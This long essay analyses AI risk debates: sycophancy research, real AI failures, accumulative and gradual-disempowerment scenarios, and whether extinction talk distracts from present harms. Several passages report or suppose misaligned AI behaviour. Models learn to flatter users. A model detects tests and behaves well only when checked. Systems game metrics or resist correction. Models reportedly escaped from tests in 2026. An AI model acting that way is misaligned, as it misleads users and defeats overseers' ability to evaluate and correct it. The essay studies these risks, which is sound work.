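It is less clear how sycophancy gets into the models. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta examined three sets of human ratings of the kind companies use in training. They found only a weak preference for agreeable answers, often in cases where the user was right. In one set, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 28.4% of the time and the less agreeable one 19.8% of the time, with ties in the rest. This complicates the story that people teach chatbots to flatter them, although a small bias in the ratings can still matter if training amplifies it.

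Bhattacharjee and colleagues observed such amplification in a second experiment. Companies increasingly use one AI model to score another's answers, so the researchers had a model write scoring guides for attractive qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony still rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained some small models on guides that rewarded each quality and others on guides that rewarded its opposite. After 10 training steps, models rewarded for the qualities wrongly agreed with users 0.34 percentage points more often than models rewarded for the opposites. After 1,000 steps the gap was 2.95 points. The experiment shows how a proxy can go wrong, but it doesn't measure how often this happens, because the researchers deliberately picked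 20 qualities likely to cause trouble, and 20 random ones produced effects in both directions.

Some companies have done much better than others at preventing sycophancy. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found rates of wrongful agreement from 0.18% to 47.88% on questions designed to provoke it. Every model did worse after reading a short profile of the user, by 7 points on average. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026), which tested models on medical questions, found that larger models in the Qwen 3 family resisted pressure better than smaller ones. So more capable models don't always exploit a flawed proxy more, at least when the flaw is as well known as this one.

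### Learning from real failures

If present systems already fail in ways that worry safety researchers, those researchers should be able to learn from the failures. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) match three of the five problems in the original *Concrete Problems* agenda with real cases. They argue that safety researchers should check their theories against what has gone wrong in practice, because a theory alone can be wrong about what causes accidents.

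One of the three problems is how a system can learn by trial and error without hurting anyone. Raji and Dobbe give the example of an Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's software failed to identify a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how drivers behaved, but federal investigators found that they rarely did, and blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". A safety researcher might treat the crash as a failure of supervision and design a better way to supervise drivers, but that would not by itself make managers use it.

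Their example of a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016 is similar. Safety researchers have worked hard to make systems that people can interrupt, and the driver could have overridden the car's autopilot at any time. But the driver had come to rely on the car and wasn't ready to act, so being able to override it didn't help.

IBM's Watson shows what can happen when engineers can't get the data they need. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of Watson meant to advise on cancer treatment. Privacy law blocked access to patient records, so the system relied on official guidelines and journal articles instead. Its advice was often too general to be useful. Watson didn't adapt when a new drug changed the treatment of some lung cancers based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors never trusted the system with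 real patients, and the center ended the project.

Raji and Dobbe are right that these cases reveal things a purely technical account would miss, especially about the people who are supposed to supervise a system. Researchers can use their method to study a fatal car crash and improve the next car, but nobody could do that after an extinction. For the worst risks, researchers have to rely partly on theory and on smaller failures of the same kind. Such failures were scarce when Raji and Dobbe wrote, but since the summer of 2026, when models escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, researchers have had at least a few real cases of lost control to study.

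### Where the parallel stops

Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the bias in the health-care algorithm because it didn't behave differently when someone was checking it, and because they had a better measure of how ill the patients were, which was what everyone wanted to know. A more capable system might behave differently when checked, and researchers might not have a better measure to compare it against.

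A system that can detect when it is being tested might behave well only during tests. Suppose a model would do something harmful in 5% of real tasks but detects 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in them. An auditor who ran 1,000 tests would expect to see harm in only 0.5 of them (1,000 × 1% × 5%), and would quite likely see none. Running ten times as many tests would help a little, but the auditor would still estimate the rate of harm at 0.05%, a hundred times too low. A bias audit can't correct for this, because it depends on behaviour in the test being a fair sample of behaviour elsewhere.

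People also need to be able to tell good work from bad, which in the formula above means estimating *V* independently of *P*. Doctors can count a patient's illnesses, and OpenAI's testers could sense that something was off. If a system designed a power grid or a new virus-detection method that no human expert understood, its overseers might have only the proxy to judge it by. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, add that AI systems will probably do so much work, so quickly, that people could not closely oversee it even if they understood each piece.

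The health-care algorithm also could not prevent its makers from changing what it predicted. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is frightening because it would have a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal. If future systems do resist correction, a company could become excellent at choosing fair targets and still lose control of its systems.

Some skills from work on present harms should carry over to work on catastrophic ones. Kasirzadeh points out that interpretability research began partly as a response to social harms and now contributes to research on existential risk, though she adds that researchers must still work out what else they would need. A lab that has learned to distrust its own metrics has a better chance of noticing that a dangerous model is gaming them. Neglecting present failures is therefore a missed opportunity for safety research. But safety researchers who don't study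 bias aren't necessarily making a catastrophe more likely, since many of them work on problems that audits can't solve.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Present harms could accumulate into a catastrophe even without superintelligence. Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken the systems society depends on, until something triggers a collapse that society can't recover from.

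She compares accumulation to climate change, in which no single emission matters much but the total does. The two hypotheses differ in where the trouble starts (one superintelligent system or many ordinary ones), how it spreads (everywhere at once or through particular parts of society), and how quickly it becomes irreversible.

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulation with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER" after the initials of the harms involved. Several problems have been getting worse side by side:

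- **Manipulation.** Fakes and personalised propaganda have polluted public debate so badly that rational discussion is nearly impossible.
- **Insecurity.** Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, small laboratories design pathogens with AI, and people can't tell genuine messages from fakes.
- **Surveillance and lost trust.** Governments watch everyone, and people censor themselves.
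- **Economic instability.** Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.
- **Rights violations.** Breaches of privacy are routine, and discriminatory profiling deepens inequality.

The collapse then unfolds roughly as follows:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents.
2. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and people riot.
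3. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order together. AI systems with minor faults begin to fail badly in hospitals and communication networks.
4. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

Some of the harms on this list contribute much more than others. Disinformation has a clear role, because it stops people from cooperating when they most need to. Discriminatory profiling has hardly any, and events would probably unfold in much the same way without it. People who have suffered unfair automated decisions may plausibly be less willing to trust the authorities in an emergency, but Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how large this effect would be, and she acknowledges that not all social harms have existential implications. Her hypothesis therefore gives us a reason to worry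 more about some present harms, but not obviously about biased credit limits.

The scenario's trigger, a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, could be a catastrophe even in a healthy society, so we can't tell how much the years of smaller harms contributed to the outcome.

Accumulation also requires society to repair damage more slowly than it occurs. Suppose society starts with a strength of 100 and can survive any shock smaller than its current strength. If AI harms reduce that strength by 3 points a year and repairs restore 2, it falls to 50 after 50 years, and a shock of 60, which society could have survived at the start, would destroy it. If repairs restore 3 points a year, strength stays at 100 indefinitely, however many harms make up the yearly loss. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why counting harms isn't enough to determine whether damage accumulates.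 Kasirzadeh's hypothesis becomes more worrying if, as she suggests, the damage also makes repairs less effective.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a local crisis can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. COVID-19 shows how fast trouble can spread, but it is a poor example of permanent collapse because economies and supply chains recovered. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She answers that the complexity is realistic and that researchers can look for early warning signs, but she concedes that identifying them is still an open problem.

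### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues come to a similar worry from AI safety research. They argue that if AI kept improving without any sudden leap or any plot by the machines, the result would be gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state until they can't get it back.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without people. They note that workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Governments also need taxes from workers, and armies need soldiers. If AI could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, companies that kept people in charge would lose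 out to those that didn't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to do what its citizens wanted.

Losses in one area would then weaken people's position in the others. For example, voters might try to protect jobs through the law, but companies enriched by automation could spend more to influence both lawmakers and voters.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps on a universal basic income, but lose influence over the economy. Disempowerment becomes absolute when AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the same path from lost jobs to people who can't meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think that this could end in extinction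 and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it. Making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough, because the designers would be under the same competitive pressure as everyone else.

The two scenarios would feel very different to someone living through them. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, society visibly breaks down, with blackouts and riots. In relative disempowerment, the economy is booming, and there might be no scandal for an ethics researcher to expose. This could happen even in a society that had eliminated biased software.

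One kind of present harm, the automated decision that nobody can explain or undo, closely resembles gradual disempowerment. A claimant who loses a benefit this way has lost influence over an institution that is supposed to serve them, and so has the official who can't reverse the decision. If agencies get used to working like that, it will probably be harder to put people back in charge. AI ethics work on appeals and accountability therefore has a stronger claim to be relevant to existential risk than most other work in the field, though the researchers who do it rarely describe it that way.

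### Whether people would push back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse, and that they describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He thinks history makes this implausible, because people interpret new technologies, organise against them and change how others use them. He borrows the image of technology opening a door that people must then decide to walk through.

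The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and answer that the same pressures would undermine the means of coordinating. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens do resist surveillance, but governments respond with more of it. She also allows for temporary recoveries. Still, neither account explains why resistance should fail so consistently, and Jedlička is right that this is a large gap.

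OpenAI heard complaints about the GPT-4o update and withdrew it within days, which is a small example of correction working. But milder sycophancy persisted in many models, according to the research from 2026. Companies may be much better at correcting harms that embarrass them than harms their users enjoy.

Resistance wouldn't necessarily make the world safer, either. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause upheaval before any such AI exists, much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. He calls this a social singularity. If he is right, the future is less predictable than either scenario implies.

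### Telling recoverable harms from permanent ones

Society can recover from most present harms in ways that their victims cannot. Adam Raine's parents will not get their son back, and someone wrongfully arrested can lose a job or a home. But a country can compensate victims, replace bad software and pass better laws, without lasting damage to humanity's prospects. Harms would threaten those prospects only if they damaged the means of repair, such as courts, elections, reliable news and people who still know how to do the work without AI.

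Some kinds of evidence would help to show whether that is happening:

| What to watch | Suggests lasting damage | Suggests recoverable harm |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks such as large cyberattacks | Each recovery takes longer than the last | Recoveries take no longer, or get faster |
| Failures of AI systems | A failure in one sector regularly brings down others | Most failures stay in one sector |
| Systems known to do harm | Institutions keep them because they can no longer manage without them | Institutions repair or withdraw them |
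| Workers' share of income | It falls steeply and stays low | It holds steady or recovers |

The evidence so far leans towards recoverable harm. OpenAI withdrew its update, xAI eventually restricted Grok's image tool, and workers' share of American income had been stable for a century when Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025. But this is not very reassuring. The workers' share was stable while machines could not replace most human thinking, so that stability is a poor guide to a period when they can. Harms that were building towards a catastrophe would also look much like ordinary trouble in their early years.

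A weaker version of the accumulative hypothesis is easier to defend because it doesn't require present harms to destroy civilisation by themselves. They could still make it worse at dealing with a decisive threat. If a dangerous model escaped and began copying itself, officials would have to believe the first reports and persuade the public to accept drastic measures, such as shutting down data centres. Convincing fakes and years of distrust would make both harder. On this version, deepfakes and disinformation are the present harms that people worried about extinction have most reason to take seriously.

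## Whether attention to extinction risk takes attention from present harms

Critics of AI safety often argue that talk of extinction is a distraction, and that the harms AI already causes would get more attention if there were less of it. Experiments suggest that reading about extinction doesn't make ordinary people less worried about present harms. There is much less evidence about legislators, editors and funders, who can attend to only a few things at once, but what exists gives the distraction hypothesis little support.

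### The critics' case

The best-known version of this argument is Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, which Huw Price called "little short of reckless". Its first reason is that belief in all-powerful AI makes countries compete to build it, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the arguments for regulating them. Its second is that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

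In Scientific American the same year, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender applied the argument to regulators, writing that AI companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". The ethicists in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* also blame reporters who invite predictions of disaster.

The alarm of September 2026 revived the argument. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), called extinction a fantasy that helps the industry raise money, because a machine able to destroy humanity sounds worth paying for. The following week, Branko Marcetic complained in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that people were so fixated on superintelligence that "we're forgetting AI is already causing real harm".

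Marcetic doesn't object to investigating rogue AI agents. His examples of neglected harms include students who let chatbots do their thinking, and a false chatbot report that nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship. Officials called off the operation after planes had taken off. The ship example makes it hard to separate present harms from catastrophic risks, because Marcetic's point is that an ordinary chatbot error could have led to nuclear war.

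Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made a milder complaint in a November interview with Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. He thinks we should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but that this worry is taking attention from "1,000 other things" that are already going to happen, such as AI's effect on jobs. He would also like more discussion of AI's benefits, for example in tutoring and health care.

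"Attention" can mean an amount or a share. Suppose a newspaper runs 20 stories about AI in an ordinary month, 10 of them about present harms. During an alarm about extinction risk, it runs 60, of which 12 are about present harms. Their share has fallen from 50% to 20%, so Mollick's complaint would seem right to readers. But their number has risen, so the distraction hypothesis is false in this case unless the newspaper would have run more than 12 such stories without the alarm.

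### A reconstruction of the argument

Most advocates state the hypothesis in a sentence or two, so it is hard to tell how the distraction is supposed to happen. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned it into an explicit argument:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, it leads companies to steer discussion towards future risks, and it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
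2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect is real, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Risto Uuk, one of the colleagues, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. The institute has an interest in the answer, so the evidence for each verdict is worth examining.

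| Claimed effect | Is it real? | Does talk of extinction cause it? | Would it distract from present harms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence that it does. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, because the money could support work on both |
| Executives dominate policy debates | Partly. Academics and many others also speak up about extinction | Probably not. Executives already had money and power | Lobbying for self-regulation could, but fear of extinction strengthens the case for regulation |
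| Companies steer discussion to future risks | Little evidence | Probably not. OpenAI allegedly tried to stop its staff from reporting safety risks to regulators | Somewhat, if companies also play down current harms |
| Politicians write laws about future AI | Mostly not. California passed laws on deepfakes in 2024 | Apparently not. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | It could in principle |

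They also reject the second premise, because attention to one problem need not reduce attention to another. A reader who starts to worry about extinction might take more interest in everything that can go wrong with AI. Still, they concede there could be "some" distraction. For example, someone worried about bias might want companies to clean up their training data, while someone worried about extinction might consider that useless and prefer other rules.

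Overall, they judge the claims "largely unsupported", which is fair but doesn't mean the claims are false. Their verdict on politicians is the weakest, since it depends heavily on what one governor did in one year. California's legislature had to pass the bill on catastrophic risk before Gavin Newsom could veto it, so legislators must have spent time on it. The reconstruction also leaves out other ways distraction might happen. For example, a young researcher could choose to study loss of control instead of discrimination without the involvement of any executive or politician.

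### Experiments with news headlines

The best evidence on public opinion comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, and preregistered their hypotheses and methods for all three before collecting the data.

- **Study 1** (February 2024) had 3,000 American participants.
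- **Study 2** (May 2024) had 1,500 American and 1,500 British participants.
- **Study 3** (June 2024) had 4,800 American participants.

Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants in each study into four groups. One group read five headlines and opening passages about existential risk. Another read five about immediate risks, such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read none. The researchers took the headlines from real news stories and used ChatGPT to rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

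Participants then rated various risks. In Study 1 they rated AI's capability to cause them. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately about likelihood over the next ten years and impact. In Study 3 they asked all three questions.

The table shows how much higher or lower people rated each risk after reading the extinction headlines, compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because, with so many comparisons, a few will look significant by chance. By convention, an adjusted p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

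| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
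| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, so participants were clearly attentive. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those risks should have fallen. Instead, most rose slightly, and the only significant change was an increase.

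The exception is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2. People who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred, as the distraction hypothesis predicts, and the result only just missed significance. Study 3 was larger and found no such drop. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as Study 2's is unlikely, though a small one is still possible. But Study 2 included British participants and asked each person about one randomly chosen risk of each type, whereas Study 3 asked Americans about all of them. The drop was probably a fluke, but it could reflect one of these differences.

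In Study 3, all four groups, including the people who had just read about extinction, thought AI was more capable of causing immediate risks than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because existential risks include human extinction. Perhaps people find it hard to rate extinction on a ten-point scale.

### What the experiments leave out

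Someone can rate every risk ten out of ten, but a legislator can't hold a hearing on every risk. Critics such as Hanna and Bender worry mainly about attention that is limited in this way, and Hoes and Gilardi didn't study anyone who has to ration it. In Studies 1 and 2 they also asked people to rank the risks, which at least forces a choice, but they base their conclusions on the ratings.

Editors, legislators and funders also react to each other. An editor might lead with extinction risk because rival papers have done so, a senator might then call for a hearing, and a foundation might change its priorities in response. This could happen even if no voter's opinion had changed. An experiment in which people read five headlines alone at a computer can't detect these reactions.

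The experiments also cannot show what happens after months of coverage. By early 2024 people in the control group had already seen a year of news about AI and extinction, so Hoes and Gilardi were measuring the effect of slightly more of it. People who had never heard of the idea might have responded differently.

The results matter for politics in one way, because legislators who follow public opinion have no reason to stop addressing present harms if voters still worry about them most.

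### What happened after 2023

To find out whether attention had actually shifted, Erich Grunewald compared what happened before and after the warnings of spring 2023. Swoboda and colleagues rely on this evidence for much of their case. Grunewald works in AI governance and is closer to AI safety than to AI ethics, but is frank about how weak each of the five strands is:

- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. On the other hand, three of the four discussions of risk at that year's British AI Safety Summit concerned existential risk.
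- **Web searches.** Interest in most present harms, and in the people and groups who campaign against them, held steady or grew.
- **Followers.** Several well-known AI ethics advocates gained followers on Twitter faster than before.
- **Funding.** Organisations that work on present harms continued to win large grants.
- **The environment.** Concern about climate change doesn't seem to have stopped countries from reducing air pollution, though it's hard to know what they would have done otherwise.

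Grunewald also used a statistical model to estimate how interest in existential risk affected other searches. When that interest rose by one standard deviation, searches for copyright fell by 0.3, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, Joy Buolamwini's campaign group, rose by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model assumes that nothing outside it influenced both kinds of search, which Grunewald admits is almost certainly wrong.

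Several of these facts are now out of date. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025), policymakers at the international summit in Paris in February 2025 shifted their focus away from existential risk. The article calls this "all to the good" while resources are so limited, but urges policymakers not to forget the danger.

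That change allows a rough test of the distraction hypothesis. If talk of extinction had been holding back work on present harms, such work should have gained ground once politicians lost interest in extinction, but work on bias did not. Britain's AI Security Institute dropped bias from its work in the same month as the Paris summit, and in July the Trump administration proposed deleting diversity and misinformation from its guide to AI risks. The test is imperfect because Trump's return to office changed so much else. But Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a hoax, so a preoccupation with extinction can hardly explain his administration's attitude to bias.

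Other present harms got more attention. In July 2026, two months before the alarm, members of Congress were introducing bills on chatbots, deepfakes and data centres (Constantin, 2026, *Congress's AI bill pile-up*). The more obvious explanation for the chatbot bills is that parents had told the public how their children died, though one could also read the bills as evidence that present harms get more attention when extinction is out of the news.

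### Which warnings make people act

Search data support that explanation. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that few people searched for "AI extinction" even after the open letter and the extinction statement of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including Adam Raine's. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search figures are volatile, but on this measure, the reports raised interest in regulation more than the two warnings did.

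Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that run campaigns or advise on policy, and they want the public to demand protection from catastrophic risks. To find out which arguments would work, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving every message a top rating.

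Messages about jobs did best on average, and all three messages about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall. It ranked last or second-to-last of the six themes in most groups, and only fourth even among 18- to 24-year-olds.

The results don't show a clear split between present harms and catastrophes. Weapons of mass destruction, the other catastrophic theme, did better than inequality or mental health. Fear of losing a job to AI is also partly about the future. With only three messages per theme, one bad message can make a theme look weak. Mental health scored poorly mainly because of a message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, and without that message the theme's average was neutral.

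A warning can hold people's attention without leading them to act, so talk of extinction could distract people from present harms even if it persuades few of them. Critics would then have more reason to complain, because extinction would fill the news without producing any pressure for regulation.

The study is already partly out of date. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that years of warnings had failed to mobilise the public partly because people defend themselves psychologically against reminders of death. Less than a year later, Jacob Coxon's posts put extinction at the top of the news. By December, Senator Bernie Sanders was saying that AI had been "a major campaign issue" in the midterm elections, as quoted in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Sanders isn't a neutral judge, since he is campaigning for a ban on superintelligence,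 but it is no longer safe to assume that only concrete, personal harms can make AI a political issue.

Their strategy also reverses the distraction hypothesis, because attention to present harms is meant to help the campaign against extinction. They hope that anger about chatbots' effects on children will lead to rules, such as safety tests before release, that would also protect people from catastrophes.

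### Congress during the alarm of 2026

The weeks after Coxon's resignation are the best test so far of what happens when extinction dominates the news. Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, as Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports. Their proposals included:

- a bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran to make developers build a "kill switch" that a person could use to shut down an AI system
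- a plan by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence
- a bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems
- the Frontier Act, a broader regulation bill from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte

Several of these proposals already existed, but the alarm gave their sponsors a reason to push for them. The sharp contrast with the chatbots and deepfakes of July is what we would expect if the distraction hypothesis were true. It also counts against Nature's claim that doomsday talk weakens the case for regulation, since the talk made many legislators more eager to regulate.

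There is less sign that present harms lost anything. Time for votes was the scarcest resource in Congress that month, because the House had only four days left in session before the elections. House leaders planned to use some of that time for a bill on data centres, but showed no sign of scheduling a broader AI bill. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that none of three bills prompted by fears of advanced AI, including Senator Kennedy's, had a date for a vote. Unless these bills reach the floor, they can't take time there from bills on present harms such as deepfakes.

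Attention to extinction risk could still have distracted committees and offices from present harms earlier in the process. One senior Democrat told Solender that "it would be a waste" to have staff learn about AI in depth when a special committee could do so instead. Staff in an office like that might well read only one briefing on AI, and in September that briefing would probably have been about extinction.

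By December, according to Newsweek, the bills waiting in committee ranged from copyright to kill switches, and legislators were also trying to protect children who use AI. Extinction seems to have been added to their other concerns, but introducing a bill takes little effort, so a long list is weak evidence of which bills members will fight for. Counting the hearings, amendments and votes on chatbots, deepfakes and discrimination before and after 8 September, the day Coxon posted, would be more informative. The comparison would have to allow for the election, which disrupted everything in Congress that autumn.

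### The news during the alarm

Editors had to make sharper choices than legislators, since a news programme can have only one lead story. In mid-September, the American networks' evening news led with AI doom. *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026) reports this in a partisan article that accuses the media of hysteria. Ball makes a related complaint that journalists hardly questioned where the claims came from. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable", the presenter answered only "Wow. Oh my god."

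But stories about present harms kept appearing. CNN published its investigation of the Chinese ship on 18 September, at the height of the alarm. On the same day, On the Media's public radio programme *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026) spent about 20 minutes on extinction and nearly 30 on two current problems: companies that use Reddit to manipulate chatbots' answers, and chatbots that persuade people better than other people can. The alarm may even have helped some of these stories get published. Marcetic's article about war and education opens with the debate over extinction, and Jacobin might not have wanted the article without that debate.

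A few examples can't show how much coverage changed overall. A lead story about extinction risk might have displaced a report about wrongful arrests, but it more likely displaced something unrelated to AI, because most news isn't about AI.

### A contest over who gets heard

Some people who worry about extinction explain the dispute more cynically, as a contest for status between two rival groups. They point out that people rarely make such complaints about other subjects. Nobody accuses campaigners against drunk driving of distracting the public from speeding. The same organisations often campaign on both, so publicity for one cause helps the other.

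AI is different because separate groups raise the two alarms. If the public decides that Eliezer Yudkowsky was right about extinction, it will probably take him more seriously on other subjects. It may also take Timnit Gebru less seriously, even about biased software, because she was so dismissive of the danger. Each group can therefore lose respect when the other gains it, even if there is enough attention for both problems. The people who offer this explanation don't think anyone reasons this way consciously. They advise their own side to argue for work on extinction without saying it should happen *instead of* work on present harms.

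This explains some of what the critics write. Two of their complaints are openly about who counts as an expert. Nature objected to who was dominating the conversation as well as to what they were saying. Emily Bender, whom Ball quotes, lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

It works less well for other critics. Mollick accepts that extinction is worth worrying about, and his list of neglected subjects includes the benefits of AI, so he doesn't fit comfortably into either group. People also don't simply follow their political side. The day after Jacobin published Seymour's attack on doomsaying, the magazine published Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), which warns the left against dismissing real dangers as hype. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk*, thinks the quarrel hides a more important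 division, between people who want to make AI more profitable and people who want to make it more human.

A simpler explanation is that many critics believe the danger is imaginary. A cancer doctor whose patients keep asking about miracle diets will call the diets a distraction, and doesn't need to belong to a rival group to do so. Critics who think extinction is a fantasy will consider any time spent on it wasted, even if none of that time would have gone to present harms, while someone who thinks the risk is large will consider the time well spent even if some of it would have. Grunewald concluded that the two sides would do better to argue about how big the risks are.

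Competition over who is treated as an expert on AI could still do damage. If television producers always ask researchers from Anthropic to explain AI, viewers may hear little from people who study wrongful arrests or benefit decisions, even if the total time devoted to AI doubles. The same could happen in Congress if committees choose their witnesses from the news. Counting how often each group testifies and appears on air, before and after September 2026, would test the distraction hypothesis more directly than asking the public what it fears.

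## Whether catastrophic risk should come first

People who put catastrophic risk first can agree that present harms are serious. They usually argue that because a disaster could kill billions, even a tiny reduction in its probability may save more lives than spending the same money on present harms. With plausible numbers, the argument works even if we ignore future generations. But it depends on how much the money would reduce the risk, which nobody can measure, and it doesn't settle what we owe people whom AI is harming now.

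### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists compare problems by their scale (how much good it would do to solve them), their tractability (how much progress extra effort would make) and their neglectedness (how little effort they already get). One way to make this exact is to multiply three ratios:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% more resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% more resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

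The ratios on the right are scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Together they give the marginal value of money, which is the good the next dollar does. A million dollars increases a field's funding by 10% if it has $10 million, but by only 0.01% if it has $10 billion.

Catastrophic risk clearly exceeds present harms in scale. Those who put it first also consider it neglected, but whether it is depends on how much people spend on it. Tractability is the weakest part of their case, because it is hard to know whether research on controlling future systems will work.

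### Counting only people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley show that the argument for putting catastrophic risk first doesn't depend on counting enormous numbers of future people, though many people associate it with longtermism. They also think the longtermist version goes too far, since it would justify imposing extreme burdens on people today for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would never accept that.

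The calculation starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war over the next century. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85% per decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures, from better vaccines to AI safety research, that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume that it would cut the risk of a global catastrophe, which they define as one that kills at least 5 billion people, by 0.1 percentage points. They then value the benefit as follows:

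1. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5 in 9. Cutting the risk by 0.1 points saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
2. The lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses for the value of saving a life is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion.
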